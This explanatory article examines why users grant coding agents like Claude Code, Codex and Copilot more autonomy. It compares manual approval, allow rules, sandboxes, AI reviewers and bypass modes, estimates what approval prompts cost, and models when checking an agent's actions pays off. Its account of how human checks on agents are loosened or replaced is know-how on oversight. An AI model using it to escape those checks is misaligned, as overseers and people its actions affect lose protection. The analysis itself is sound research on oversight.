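# How productivity gains push individual users to give AI agents more autonomy

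## What does it mean to give a coding agent more autonomy?

A coding agent is a software system in which a large language model uses tools to read and edit files, run terminal commands and call online services. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, the code editor Cursor and Amazon's Kiro. Each can ask the user before acting or act without asking, and the user has considerable control over which it does. Asking takes the user's time and stalls the agent until the user answers, so users have a reason to let it act without asking. But when an unapproved action goes wrong, it can harm people who did not choose that setting.

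"Autonomy" here means the share of an agent's actions that take effect before any person has agreed to them. The underlying model can be the same under every setting, but the settings differ in who, if anyone, can reject a command before it runs.

### Three failing tests, five tool calls

A small job shows the difference. Anthropic describes it turn by turn in its documentation for developers who build on Claude Code. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first calls the terminal tool to run `npm test`, the project's test command, and gets three failures. It then reads two files, the code and its tests. Next it edits auth.ts and reruns the tests, and all three pass. In the last turn, the model calls no tool and writes a one-line report, which ends the job.

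In this cycle, called the agent loop, the model outputs a request for an action, known as a tool call. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and feeds the result back in, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an output with no tool call. Codex works this way. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that the main product of a run is often the code Codex has changed on the user's machine, and that the closing message may be just a line or two about it.

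A permission prompt halts the agent until the user allows or refuses an action the model has requested. In Claude Code's Manual mode, prompts appear before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but the agent can read files in the project without asking. Of the five tool calls in the auth.ts job, the two file reads run without a prompt, while the first test run, the edit and the second test run each wait for the user's approval. If the user refuses one, the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

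Three prompts for one bug is a small burden, but a larger job, such as restructuring a module and updating its tests, can take dozens of tool calls and require many more prompts. Each approval can also allow more than it appears to. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can run any command that the user could run from the same terminal. A user who approves `npm test` approves whatever the project's test script contains. If that script connects to a live customer database, the job involves that database as well as auth.ts.

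### The settings, from least freedom to most

The setting just described is manual approval. Some products also offer a halfway setting that drops the prompts for file edits but keeps most others. Claude Code's accept-edits mode does this, and also runs common file commands such as `mkdir` and `rm` inside the project folder without asking. In the auth.ts job, it would cut the prompts from three to two.

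With an allow rule, the user agrees once that all actions of a given kind may run, and the prompts for that kind stop. A rule for `npm test` would leave only one prompt in the auth.ts job, the one for the edit. Broader rules give the agent more freedom. Kiro's *Permissions* gives the example of `git stash pop`, a command that restores changes the user had set aside. When Kiro's command-line version asks about it, the user can save a rule for exactly that command, for `git stash` with any arguments, or for `git` with any arguments. On its face, the broadest rule also covers a forced push that overwrites a shared branch. A rule that allows `python` with any arguments is broader still, since it lets the agent run any program it can write. Claude Code suspends rules of that sort when a user switches to its AI reviewer, because otherwise few actions would reach the reviewer.

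A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. The user approves the area the agent can work in instead of each action. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default settings in a version-controlled project let it edit files and run commands inside the project folder without asking. It has no network access by default, and it asks when it needs to work outside the folder or use the network. The auth.ts job would probably run without a prompt unless the tests needed a package from the internet.

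Some sandboxes are much stricter than others. Codex blocks network access by default. Cursor also blocks it, except for a built-in list of sites that developers commonly download from. Copilot's sandbox allows outbound connections unless the user restricts them, according to Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code*.

An AI reviewer is a second model that approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. By the definition used here, this gives the agent more autonomy, because actions that used to wait for a person no longer do. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the Codex version as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", which is a fair account of the mechanism, since the same actions still need approval and only the approver has changed.

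Bypass mode removes permission prompts, though a few limits can remain. Developers call it YOLO mode, after "you only live once", and OpenAI and Microsoft have both adopted the nickname as a command. In bypass mode, Claude Code still follows rules that forbid an action outright, and it still prompts the user before running commands it recognises as deleting the home directory or the root of the disk. Starting the program with the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS` removes the prompts for those deletions too, but the rules still apply.

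The vendors do not use common names, so the table uses the names in each vendor's documentation between June and November 2026: Anthropic's for Claude Code, OpenAI's for Codex, Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* for Copilot in the VS Code editor, Cursor's *Run Modes*, and Kiro's.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex | GitHub Copilot (VS Code) | Cursor | Kiro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | Manual | `untrusted` policy with a read-only sandbox | Manual permissions | Allowlist, left empty | Supervised |
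| Allow rules | Allow rules | Rules | Always Allow | Allowlist | Always allow |
| Sandbox | Bash sandbox | Sandbox mode | Agent sandboxing | Sandboxing | Local command sandbox |
| AI reviewer | Auto mode | Auto-review | Assisted permissions | Auto-review | Approve for me |
| Bypass mode | Bypass permissions (`--dangerously-skip-permissions`) | Full access (`--yolo`) | Allow all (`/yolo`) | Run Everything | `allow-all` preset, `--trust-all-tools` |

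Settings in the same row are similar but not equivalent. Kiro's Supervised mode pauses after each turn that edits files and lets the user accept or reject the changes piece by piece, whereas Claude Code's Manual mode asks before the edit is made. Some names are also misleading. Copilot's "Autopilot" mode approves every tool call and answers the agent's own questions so the run doesn't stop. Kiro used the same name for a mode that edits files freely but asks before running commands, and has since renamed it Accept file changes.

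The order from manual to bypass is also not strict, because prompts and sandboxes are separate controls. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox sets the technical boundaries, while the approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. A Codex user can turn off every prompt and keep the sandbox, in which case the agent does what it can inside those boundaries. Copilot's Allow all likewise leaves a sandbox in place if the user has switched one on. Codex's `--yolo` and Cursor's Run Everything remove both the prompts and the sandbox. A simple count of users who have turned approval off will therefore mix people who gave an agent access to their whole machine with people who kept it in a sandbox.

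### Control before, during and after a run

Prompts are one way to control an agent before it acts. Claude Code, for example, also has a plan mode, in which the agent explores the project and proposes a plan without editing the source. The user can then approve the plan once and let the agent make the edits without asking again.

The user can interrupt an agent while it is running. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the current tool call immediately, and a typed correction reaches the model as soon as the calls in progress finish. This only helps if somebody is watching, so it doesn't help users who turned off approval prompts so they could do something else.

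After a run, the user can read the diff (the lines added and removed), run the tests, and keep or discard the changes before they join the shared codebase. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it so that the user can restore it. Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a similar way to view and revert all changes. Microsoft advises users to also check changes made through terminal commands and external tools, since a list of the agent's file edits will not show all of them.

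A user who gives up approval prompts keeps the other two kinds of control. Someone in bypass mode can still read every line of the diff before accepting it, and that may well be a better time to judge the code, because the whole change and its test results are available. Anthropic suggests accept-edits mode for users who would rather review changes afterwards than approve each edit. Docker's *YOLO Mode* (2026) makes the same case for full bypass inside a sandbox, with the developer focusing on the finished change. The argument is reasonable, if limited, though Docker has a commercial interest in it because it sells such sandboxes.

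Checking an agent's work afterwards doesn't work well for actions that leave nothing to review or nothing to restore. Claude Code's saved copies cover only file edits. They cannot bring back a row deleted from a remote database, undo a deployment or recall a password sent over the network. For actions like these, a later check mostly tells the user what has already happened, and an interruption has to come within seconds. Prior approval, or a sandbox that blocks the action, is therefore most useful for a small set of actions and adds fairly little for a local edit that one keystroke can reverse.

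Users seem to treat reviewing code and approving actions as separate checks. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who work with coding agents, found that those who review an agent's code carefully do not necessarily look as closely at the actions it asks to perform. The survey also found no sign that developers who hand over more compensate by adding safeguards elsewhere. Across 110 pairings of an activity with a safeguard, greater autonomy in the activity had no significant association with the safeguard. In 48 of 77 pairings of an activity with a type of action, however, greater autonomy was associated with more frequent approval without close review. These correlations are modest, between 0.16 and 0.43, and rely on developers' self-reports.

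### From two choices to a third

For some time, users had to choose in practice between frequent permission prompts and hardly any. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that before the tool had an AI reviewer, it asked by default for approval of every file write and terminal command, so a user could not start a large task and walk away. The alternative was `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, which some developers used despite its name and Anthropic's advice to use it only in isolated environments. According to Docker, this kind of setting, known as YOLO mode, appeared first in Cursor and then in Claude Code, and most coding agents had it by 2026.

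Early versions of Codex had a single setting with three positions (suggest, auto-edit and full-auto), which OpenAI later split into separate controls for prompts and the sandbox (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Approval Modes and Sandbox Security Model*). In spring 2026, Copilot users in VS Code could choose among permission levels named Default, Bypass Approvals and Autopilot (GitHub, 2026). By June, enough people were using the looser levels, or enough employers were worried about them, that GitHub gave administrators a way to forbid what it calls "yolo mode" in *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026).

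Several coding tools added AI reviewers over the same year. Vaughan described an experimental one in Codex in March, Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in the first half of the year, and Cursor shipped Auto-review on May 29. Copilot and Kiro had their own by November. Anthropic presented auto mode as a middle option, with fewer interruptions than manual approval and less risk than no approval.

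It is less obviously a middle path in terms of user control. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that they tended toward two extremes. Users either kept a lot of control but faced constant prompts, or got few prompts but had little view of how a model was deciding for them. Only one of the five, Codex, was a dedicated coding agent, so the result may not carry over to every product in the table. But it does show that when users give up the prompts, they also give up knowing why an action went ahead.

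Fewer permission prompts benefit the user, who gets time back and can leave the agent to work, and often an employer, who gets more done. Who bears the risk depends on what the agent can reach. A botched edit to auth.ts takes the user an afternoon to fix, while a leaked credential or a deleted production table harms the employer, its customers and perhaps people who have never heard of either. Claude Code asks the user about this risk once, but doesn't ask the customers whose records are in the database. The first time someone starts an interactive session with bypass mode enabled, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for whatever the agent does without permission checks. If they accept, later sessions skip the dialog.

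## What does it cost to approve every action?

Manual approval takes up the user's attention, leaves the agent idle until the user answers, and makes some long or parallel jobs impractical. Which of these matters most depends largely on where the user is. At the terminal, the user is mainly interrupted by the requests. During a meeting, the main problem is the time the agent spends waiting. A user who has gone to bed may find in the morning that the agent stopped a few minutes after they left.

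### How often agents ask

*Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, November 10, 2026) reports that Kiro's command-line version asked for permission before 15.8% of tool calls in interactive sessions during a one-week sample. This figure seems to include sessions that began with the prompts switched off, so users who kept manual approval probably saw a higher rate.

OpenAI's figure is lower than Kiro's. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an "illustrative" snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside the company, published in April. Under manual approval, 720 of them (7.2%) would have interrupted the user. The rest ran inside the sandbox, where Codex doesn't need to ask, which probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI warns that the ratio varies with the task and the sandbox settings.

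The number of prompts a user sees depends on the length of the session, which varies widely. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex in their daily work. The median session had 25 tool calls and the average had 101, while the longest 1% had more than 1,400. At Kiro's rate, the median session would have 4 prompts, the average would have 16, and a session just long enough to be in the top 1% would have about 227. So the typical session is not much of a burden, and most prompts come from a small number of long sessions.

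Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports a similar pattern in ordinary use. In a typical Claude Code session, the user gives about four instructions, each leading to an average of 10 actions. That comes to roughly 40 actions, or about 6 permission prompts at Kiro's rate. But Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week in the tool, so even a few prompts per session would add up.

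Many of the prompts are also for trivial actions. Giri and Raina quote an Amazon employee who got 15 approval requests during a quick test, for commands as basic as `ls`, which lists the files in a folder.

### A job with 200 tool calls

A job with 200 tool calls, which is longer than about nine in ten of the sessions in TraceLab, would bring about 32 approval prompts at Kiro's rate. If the user needs 10 seconds to read and answer each one, the prompts take a little over 5 minutes of attention in total. If the user is doing something else and each prompt waits an average of 2 minutes for an answer, the agent sits idle for about 64 minutes. At the rate in OpenAI's snapshot, the same job would bring about 14 prompts, which means a little over 2 minutes of attention in the first case or about 28 minutes of idle time in the second.

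The 10 seconds and the 2 minutes are assumptions. The average can reach 2 minutes even if the user is away for only one of the 32 prompts. A user who answers 31 prompts in 10 seconds each, but leaves for an hour-long lunch just before the last one, loses about as much time as a user who takes 2 minutes to answer every prompt.

The TraceLab logs provide a partial check. The median wait for the user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and one wait in ten lasted more than 20.6 minutes. This looks close to the assumption, but a yes-or-no answer should be quicker, because these waits came between instructions, when the user had to read the result and decide what to ask for next.

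A closer measure comes from the Codex logs, which record how long each tool call took and how much of that time Codex spent running it. The remainder, which includes any wait for approval and various technical delays, averaged 1.1 seconds per call, or less than 4 minutes over 200 calls. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals explain the longest gaps, but even if approvals explained the whole remainder, the total would be far below 64 minutes. Some of these developers may have had few prompts to answer, which would pull the average down. Still, a loss of 64 minutes is probably not typical, though a user might lose that much by keeping manual approval while trying to do something else.

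The user may still be working while the agent is idle. If they spend those 64 minutes on useful work and nobody needs the agent's result until the afternoon, the delay matters very little. It matters more when the user can't continue without the result or had another job for the agent to start.

### Getting back to work

The 10 seconds cover only reading the prompt and answering it. A user who was writing a design document also has to get back into it, a delay that researchers who study interruptions call the resumption lag. According to *Task Interruptions in Requirements Engineering* (2017), the longer someone is away from a task, the longer they need to rebuild its "problem state", the information they need in mind to carry on. If getting back into the document took a minute each time (another assumption), the 32 prompts would take about 37 minutes of the user's time rather than 5.

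Users also interrupt themselves, for example by repeatedly glancing at the terminal to see whether the agent is stuck when no prompt has appeared. *A Visual Narrative Path from Switching to Resuming a Requirements Engineering Task* (2017) reports that self-interruptions are more disruptive than external ones, at least in the work of deciding what a piece of software should do.

A recent study found something similar with AI agents, which this older research didn't cover. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, interviewed 12 people at a large technology company, nearly all of whom used agents several times a day. Ten often watched the agent work to catch its mistakes, but this tended to feel like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven turned to their phones or social media. Part of the difficulty was that they couldn't predict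 how long a run would take. One said it might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour".

Leaving the agent alone didn't free these users to concentrate on something else. Pu and colleagues point out that an agent may finish, stall or ask for input at any moment, so users who leave have to keep track of both the agent and their other work. Removing the permission prompts would give them one less reason to check on the agent, but it could still finish or stall. Switching off prompts therefore probably saves only part of the attention that waiting for an agent takes up.

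### Jobs that cannot wait for an answer

In the 200-call job, each prompt takes a little of the user's attention, so halving the number of prompts roughly halves the attention required. But an overnight job stops at the first unanswered prompt, so a user who cuts the number of prompts from 30 to 3 will still wake up to a stalled agent. OpenAI's team writes of its own product that approvals "often make long-running background sessions impossible".

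*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an overnight run at the self-driving company Nuro. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready for him in the morning. Zhou says that only auto mode, Claude Code's AI reviewer, makes this kind of work possible. Bypass mode would also have kept the agent running, but Nuro considered it too dangerous to allow.

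Running agents in parallel causes a different problem, because every agent sends its approval prompts to the same person. Zhou usually has three or four sessions open, and some people have many more. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by June the heaviest 1% of daily Codex users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, spread across several agents.

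With manual approval, they would face roughly 650 prompts a day, or slightly more than one a minute for ten hours. In TraceLab, an average request took 4.3 minutes and involved about 11 tool calls, so 60 hours of work would involve roughly 9,000 calls. Applying the 7.2% rate from OpenAI's snapshot to those calls gives the daily total. These figures come from different groups of users, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but even at 300 prompts a day, nobody would work this way for long.

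Few people use agents this heavily, but large jobs have become fairly common. OpenAI estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated the human working time from transcripts, and the agent's own running time can be much shorter. Still, the figure suggests that many ordinary users could run a 200-call job.

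The timing of the requests matters as well as their number. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the user for approval once it has a plan and again when the code is ready. A user can fit two predictable requests into a working day far more easily than 32 unpredictable ones.

### Do users get more done without the prompts?

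The evidence above shows only that approval prompts take time. The evidence that users get more done by removing them is much weaker.

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026). Among Team and Enterprise customers who had adopted the tool, users of auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for others to review and merge into the shared code). Anthropic presents the increase as a benefit of interrupting users less.

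The comparison can't support that conclusion, because these users had chosen auto mode. A developer who gives agents long jobs sees many more prompts than one who asks for small fixes, and so has more reason to switch. The same developer would probably have shipped more pull requests anyway. Enthusiasm for AI tools or a project with good automated tests could also lead people both to switch and to ship more. The 25% gap could therefore appear even if auto mode made no difference to output, and Anthropic's announcement describes no adjustment for any of this. A convincing test would assign the setting at random, or at least follow the same developers before and after they switched.

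Even an increase in pull requests found in a well-controlled study would be hard to interpret. Developers using AI may split the same work into smaller pull requests or write longer code that does the same thing, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*.

Coding is also only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, considered what it would mean for total output that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa's simplest model assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI speeds up nothing else. Total output then rises by the square root of the increase in code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the output. The gain is smaller if the new code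 is wordier than the old or if much of it is barely useful. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the analysis. If the same formula applied to Anthropic's 25%, and every extra pull request were as valuable as the earlier ones, total output would rise by about 12%.

Microsoft has published a more careful study, although it concerns a different question. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) examines the company's rollout of Claude Code and Copilot's command-line version in early 2026. The study followed engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5 and had already been merging code regularly. It estimated how much they would have merged without the tools, using the records of engineers who never used them.

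Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than this estimate (95% interval: 14.5% to 33.7%). The increase showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April. As a check, the researchers ran the same analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%, interval: −10.6% to 8.6%). This makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead of their colleagues, but it can't rule out that something else changed for them in January.

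Murphy-Hill and colleagues also compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15.0% more pull requests in weeks when they used a tool on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50.1% more when they used it on five days or more. The researchers treat this as a correlation, because people may use an agent most in weeks when their tasks are easier. They disclose that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot.

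Microsoft's 24% and Anthropic's 25% come from different comparisons, and their similarity is a coincidence. Microsoft compared engineers who had adopted a command-line agent with an estimate of what they would have done without one. Anthropic compared people who already had such an agent and used it under different permission settings. Because Microsoft didn't examine permission settings, its result gives some idea of how much an agent helps, but not of how much approval prompts reduce that benefit.

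One comment from an internal Microsoft survey suggests how permission prompts could get in the way. A senior developer said each round with the agent took 10 to 15 minutes, which was useful because "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task". Switching tasks works only if the agent doesn't stop soon afterward to ask for permission.

### What users think they gain

A user deciding whether to keep the approval prompts relies on an impression of how much time removing them would save, rather than on a controlled study of their own work. Such impressions can be badly wrong.

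The best-known evidence is now mostly of historical interest. In a trial by Becker and colleagues, which METR ran in the first half of 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer when they could use AI.

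The developers mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, and they spent only 4% of their time waiting for AI output. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to agents in late 2026. The developers' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up is more relevant, since they held it despite having done similar tasks both with and without AI.

METR's later results point towards a real speedup, but they are hard to interpret. In February, METR (2026) published an update on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9% and −15% to +9%). METR believes the true speedup was probably larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefited most from AI.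 Some developers wouldn't take part if it meant doing half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. Some also worked on other things while the agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

People's own estimates are much higher. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of how much more value they produced ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey, and METR suspects this is because they know about the earlier gap between estimated and measured gains.

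None of these trials or surveys tested permission prompts, but there are good reasons to expect similar errors there. Users notice every prompt and the break in concentration it causes, but they rarely find out how the job would have gone under another setting. An agent that runs continuously may also feel more productive than one that keeps stopping, even if the user later spends the saved time correcting its work.

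Users therefore choose a setting based on the gain they perceive, whether or not anyone can measure it. The Kiro users quoted by Giri and Raina complained about approvals without counting minutes. One said that constant approval "kills momentum", and another was tired of it. Some developers in METR's second trial showed the same preference by turning down paid work rather than going without AI, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

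Such preferences can be reasonable even when the time saved is imaginary. Some developers in the first METR trial said that working with AI took less effort, which matters to the person doing the work. A user who finds approvals tiring gets relief as soon as they change the setting, even if they don't produce more code as a result.

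## When does checking stop being worth it to the user?

In deciding whether to keep checking an agent's actions, the user weighs the time and tedium of approving them against the harm that approval prevents. That harm depends on how often the agent requests something harmful, how often the user would notice, and how much of the damage would fall on the user.

### A rule for one action

Suppose an agent requests an action that has a probability p of being harmful, and that the harm would cost the user an amount L. If the user lets the action run unread, the expected loss is p × L. If the user checks it, and the check catches a harmful action with probability d, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − d) × L, but the check itself costs c. The check saves p × d × L, so it pays when

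p × d × L > c.

L is the private loss, the part of the harm that falls on the person choosing the setting. c covers the effort of reading the prompt and getting back into other work, plus any useful agent time lost. The catch rate d is the chance that the user recognises a harmful action and refuses it. Someone who doesn't know what `git push --force` does will have a low d for that command, however long they look at it.

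The rule leaves out mistaken refusals, which can add up because nearly all actions are harmless. If a careful user wrongly refuses one harmless action in a hundred, and each mistake wastes five minutes of time worth $90 an hour, that adds 7.5 cents to the average cost of a check.

### A click, a careful check or nothing

Suppose, for example, that p is 1 in 10,000 and the user's time is worth $90 an hour, or 2.5 cents a second. These numbers are illustrative, and the real p varies enormously from one command to the next.

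The user also decides how carefully to check each action. A one-second click costs 2.5 cents of the user's time, and a one-minute check costs $1.50. We assume the click catches 13.6% of harmful actions, the rate Anthropic found among paid testers who saw one dangerous command among routine prompts. We guess that the one-minute check catches 90%.

Compared with not checking at all, the click is worth it if L exceeds $0.025 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.136), or about $1,840, and the careful check is worth it if L exceeds $1.50 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.9), or about $16,700. For a user who would otherwise click, the careful check's extra 59 seconds cost $1.475 and raise the catch rate by 76.4 percentage points, so it is worth it only if L exceeds about $19,300.

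The table adds the cost of the user's time to the expected loss that remains, for a single action.

| Private loss if the action is harmful | No check | One-second click | One-minute check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.10 | $0.11 | $1.51 | No check |
| $10,000 | $1.00 | $0.89 | $1.60 | Click |
| $100,000 | $10.00 | $8.67 | $2.50 | Careful check |

So for a wide range of losses, the user's best choice is to barely read the prompt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about people who skim an agent's code changes. Reading every changed branch and running the tests takes far more effort than clicking approve, so when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, "shallow review becomes the rational response" even for someone who means to be careful.

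By the same reasoning, another second of reading is worth it if it cuts the expected loss by more than 2.5 cents. With $10,000 at stake, the total expected loss is $1, so each extra second has to raise the chance of catching a mistake by more than 2.5 percentage points.

The result changes if the prompt interrupts other work and the user needs a minute to get back into it after either kind of check. The click is then worth it only above about $112,000, and the careful check above about $33,300. The click is never the best option, because a user who has already been interrupted may as well read the prompt properly. Someone concentrating on another task is therefore better off either checking carefully or arranging not to be asked.

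### How reliability, time and stakes change the answer

If an agent becomes ten times more reliable, every threshold rises tenfold, and moving from the click to the careful check is worthwhile only above about $193,000. If the user's time becomes twice as valuable, every threshold doubles. Both changes could well happen together, because a better agent also gives the user more productive things to do than read prompts.

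Higher stakes, by contrast, make checking more worthwhile. If a user lets a more reliable agent work on a production database instead of only test files, L may rise by more than p falls. Whether a better agent justifies less checking therefore depends on what the user lets it access. A capable agent's rare mistakes may also be harder to recognise, which would lower d and make checking less worthwhile just as the stakes grow.

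Checking a few risky actions carefully can be worthwhile even when checking every action carefully would waste time, provided something can tell the user which actions are risky. Suppose 99% of prompts are for commands like `ls` that can do no harm, and the remaining 1% carry all the risk. The average p is still 1 in 10,000, but for the risky prompts it is 1 in 100, so moving from the click to the careful check is worth the time for those prompts once the loss exceeds about $193.

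### Small risks over thousands of actions

Small risks add up when agents take many actions. If each action independently has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful action among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per action, that chance is about 2% for a job with 200 tool calls. It is 63% for 10,000 calls, or roughly a hundred sessions of average length in the TraceLab logs.

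This alone doesn't mean that the user should check more. If each harmful action costs the user $1,000, then 10,000 unread actions have an expected loss of $1,000. Clicking through all of them costs $250 in time and prevents $136 of loss. Checking all of them carefully costs $15,000, or about four weeks of full-time work, and prevents $900. The user does best on average by never checking, even though they will more likely than not suffer a loss.

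Accumulation does matter if the user can't absorb the loss. A freelancer who would go out of business after deleting a client's data has good reason to spend more than the average loss to prevent the deletion, just as people pay more for insurance than they expect to claim.

Whether checking is worth it also depends on whether errors spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model in which an unreviewed error makes later unreviewed actions more harmful. If a share *a* of actions goes unreviewed, the cost per action is *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*), where *c* is the cost of a review, *h* is the basic expected harm from an unreviewed action and *β* measures how strongly errors spread. The best policy is to review everything or nothing if errors don't spread, but it can be to review only some actions if they do. For example, if *h* is 30% of the cost of a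 review and *β* is 1.5, the total cost is lowest when 78% of actions go unreviewed.

That middle ground disappears if harm is rare enough: with the same β, reviewing nothing is cheapest once h falls below a quarter of the cost of a review. In the example with a $1,000 loss, h is 10 cents and a careful check costs $1.50, so the user would still review nothing. The model also assumes that a review catches every error, and its numbers are illustrative, not estimated from data.

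### Checking to avoid wasted work

When an agent keeps building on a mistake, it wastes the user's time even if the mistake does no other damage. Zhou, Roy and colleagues modelled this problem in *When Should Users Check?* (2026). They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The users typically looked at the final result, searched the history from the beginning for the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the remaining steps.

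In one model of when to check an agent's work, each step has a known chance of success, and one wrong step makes every later step wrong. A checkpoint takes some of the user's time, but if there has been an error, it leaves fewer steps to search and redo. The model works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. It assumes that results are clearly right or wrong, and that a user who looks at a step can always tell which.

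Zhou and colleagues then tested these checkpoints on 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with checking only at the end, the checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

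This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks can save time, but only with a very unreliable agent. The simulated agent's settings gave each step an 87.5% to 93% chance of success, so it would finish only about a third of its 8- to 16-step tasks without a mistake. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. If each step failed only once in 10,000 times, the longest task would go wrong about 0.16% of the time. Redoing all 16 of its steps takes 160 seconds, so the expected time spent redoing work would be about a quarter of a second, less than anyone needs to look at a checkpoint.

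The experiment also didn't include approval of every step, so it can't show how much time users would save by giving that up. The model counts only time. Zhou and colleagues note that it leaves out financial loss, privacy breaches and permanently deleted files, and they suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

### Most steps, but only half the jobs

An agent can save the user's limited attention by asking only about unusual or risky steps. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) studied this approach using records of 251,734 purchases at a company. Its rule sends a step to a person if the situation is rare in the records, the next step is hard to predict, or a lot of money is involved.

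For an overnight run, what matters is the share of whole jobs that can finish without a person. Under one version of the rule, 72.2% of steps could go ahead without a person, but only 49.6% of purchases could finish without one. Under a stricter version, those figures fell to 53.3% and 7.1%. A single difficult step is enough for a purchase to require a person, and most purchases pass through a few common decision points.

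Pal and Bhattacharya's cost formula assigns one weight to each step the agent takes alone and a larger weight to each step that goes to a person, and can add a penalty for each error in the unsupervised steps. They tested the trade-off with a simulated agent that always took the most common next step. As they loosened the rule for when the agent could act alone, the average number of human decisions per purchase fell from 3.02 to 1.90, and the share of purchases completed correctly fell from 55.6% to 45.2%.

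Those completion rates are weak evidence about current coding agents. The simulated agent was deliberately simple, and a step counted as correct only if it matched the recorded step, even if another choice would have been just as good. The calculation also treats every human decision as correct, so d = 1. The general result about steps and whole jobs doesn't depend on these details, though the exact gap will differ in other kinds of work.

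### When someone else bears the loss

So far L has been the user's own loss. If the user bears only a tenth of the damage, total damage must reach about $193,000 before the user's share reaches the $19,300 that justifies moving from the click to the careful check. Suppose the agent could delete customer records and cause $100,000 of damage. The careful check would be worthwhile if everyone's losses counted, but the user's share is only $10,000, so the click is better for the user.

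The size of this gap depends on who bears the burden of checking as well as who bears the harm. The employer pays for most of an employee's working time. If the employee bore a tenth of the loss and a tenth of the burden of checking, the two fractions would cancel and the employee's threshold would be the same as everyone's. But the employee bears all of the tedium, the broken concentration and the pressure to finish on time. So an employee will probably still check less than the employer would like, though by less than the tenfold figure suggests.

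### Herley's argument about security advice

Computer security researchers had a similar debate long before coding agents existed. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that people who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, and that the fault lies with advice that requires too much effort. He compared the effort of following advice with the reduction in risk multiplied by the harm, which is the same test as p × d × L > c.

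In one example, an attack hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. Averaged over all users, that is just under one second per user per day. A precaution that takes each user longer than that per day uses more time than it saves, even if it stops every attack.

Herley made the same calculation for phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. He estimated US phishing losses at $60 million a year among 180 million adults online, or about 33 cents each. At the minimum wage of the time, a person would earn that in less than three minutes. Studying web addresses for one minute a day would therefore take up time worth far more than the average loss to phishing. Users also didn't bear most of the loss, because banks generally refunded it, and US rules capped a customer's liability for unauthorised transfers at $50 if they reported the loss within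 two days.

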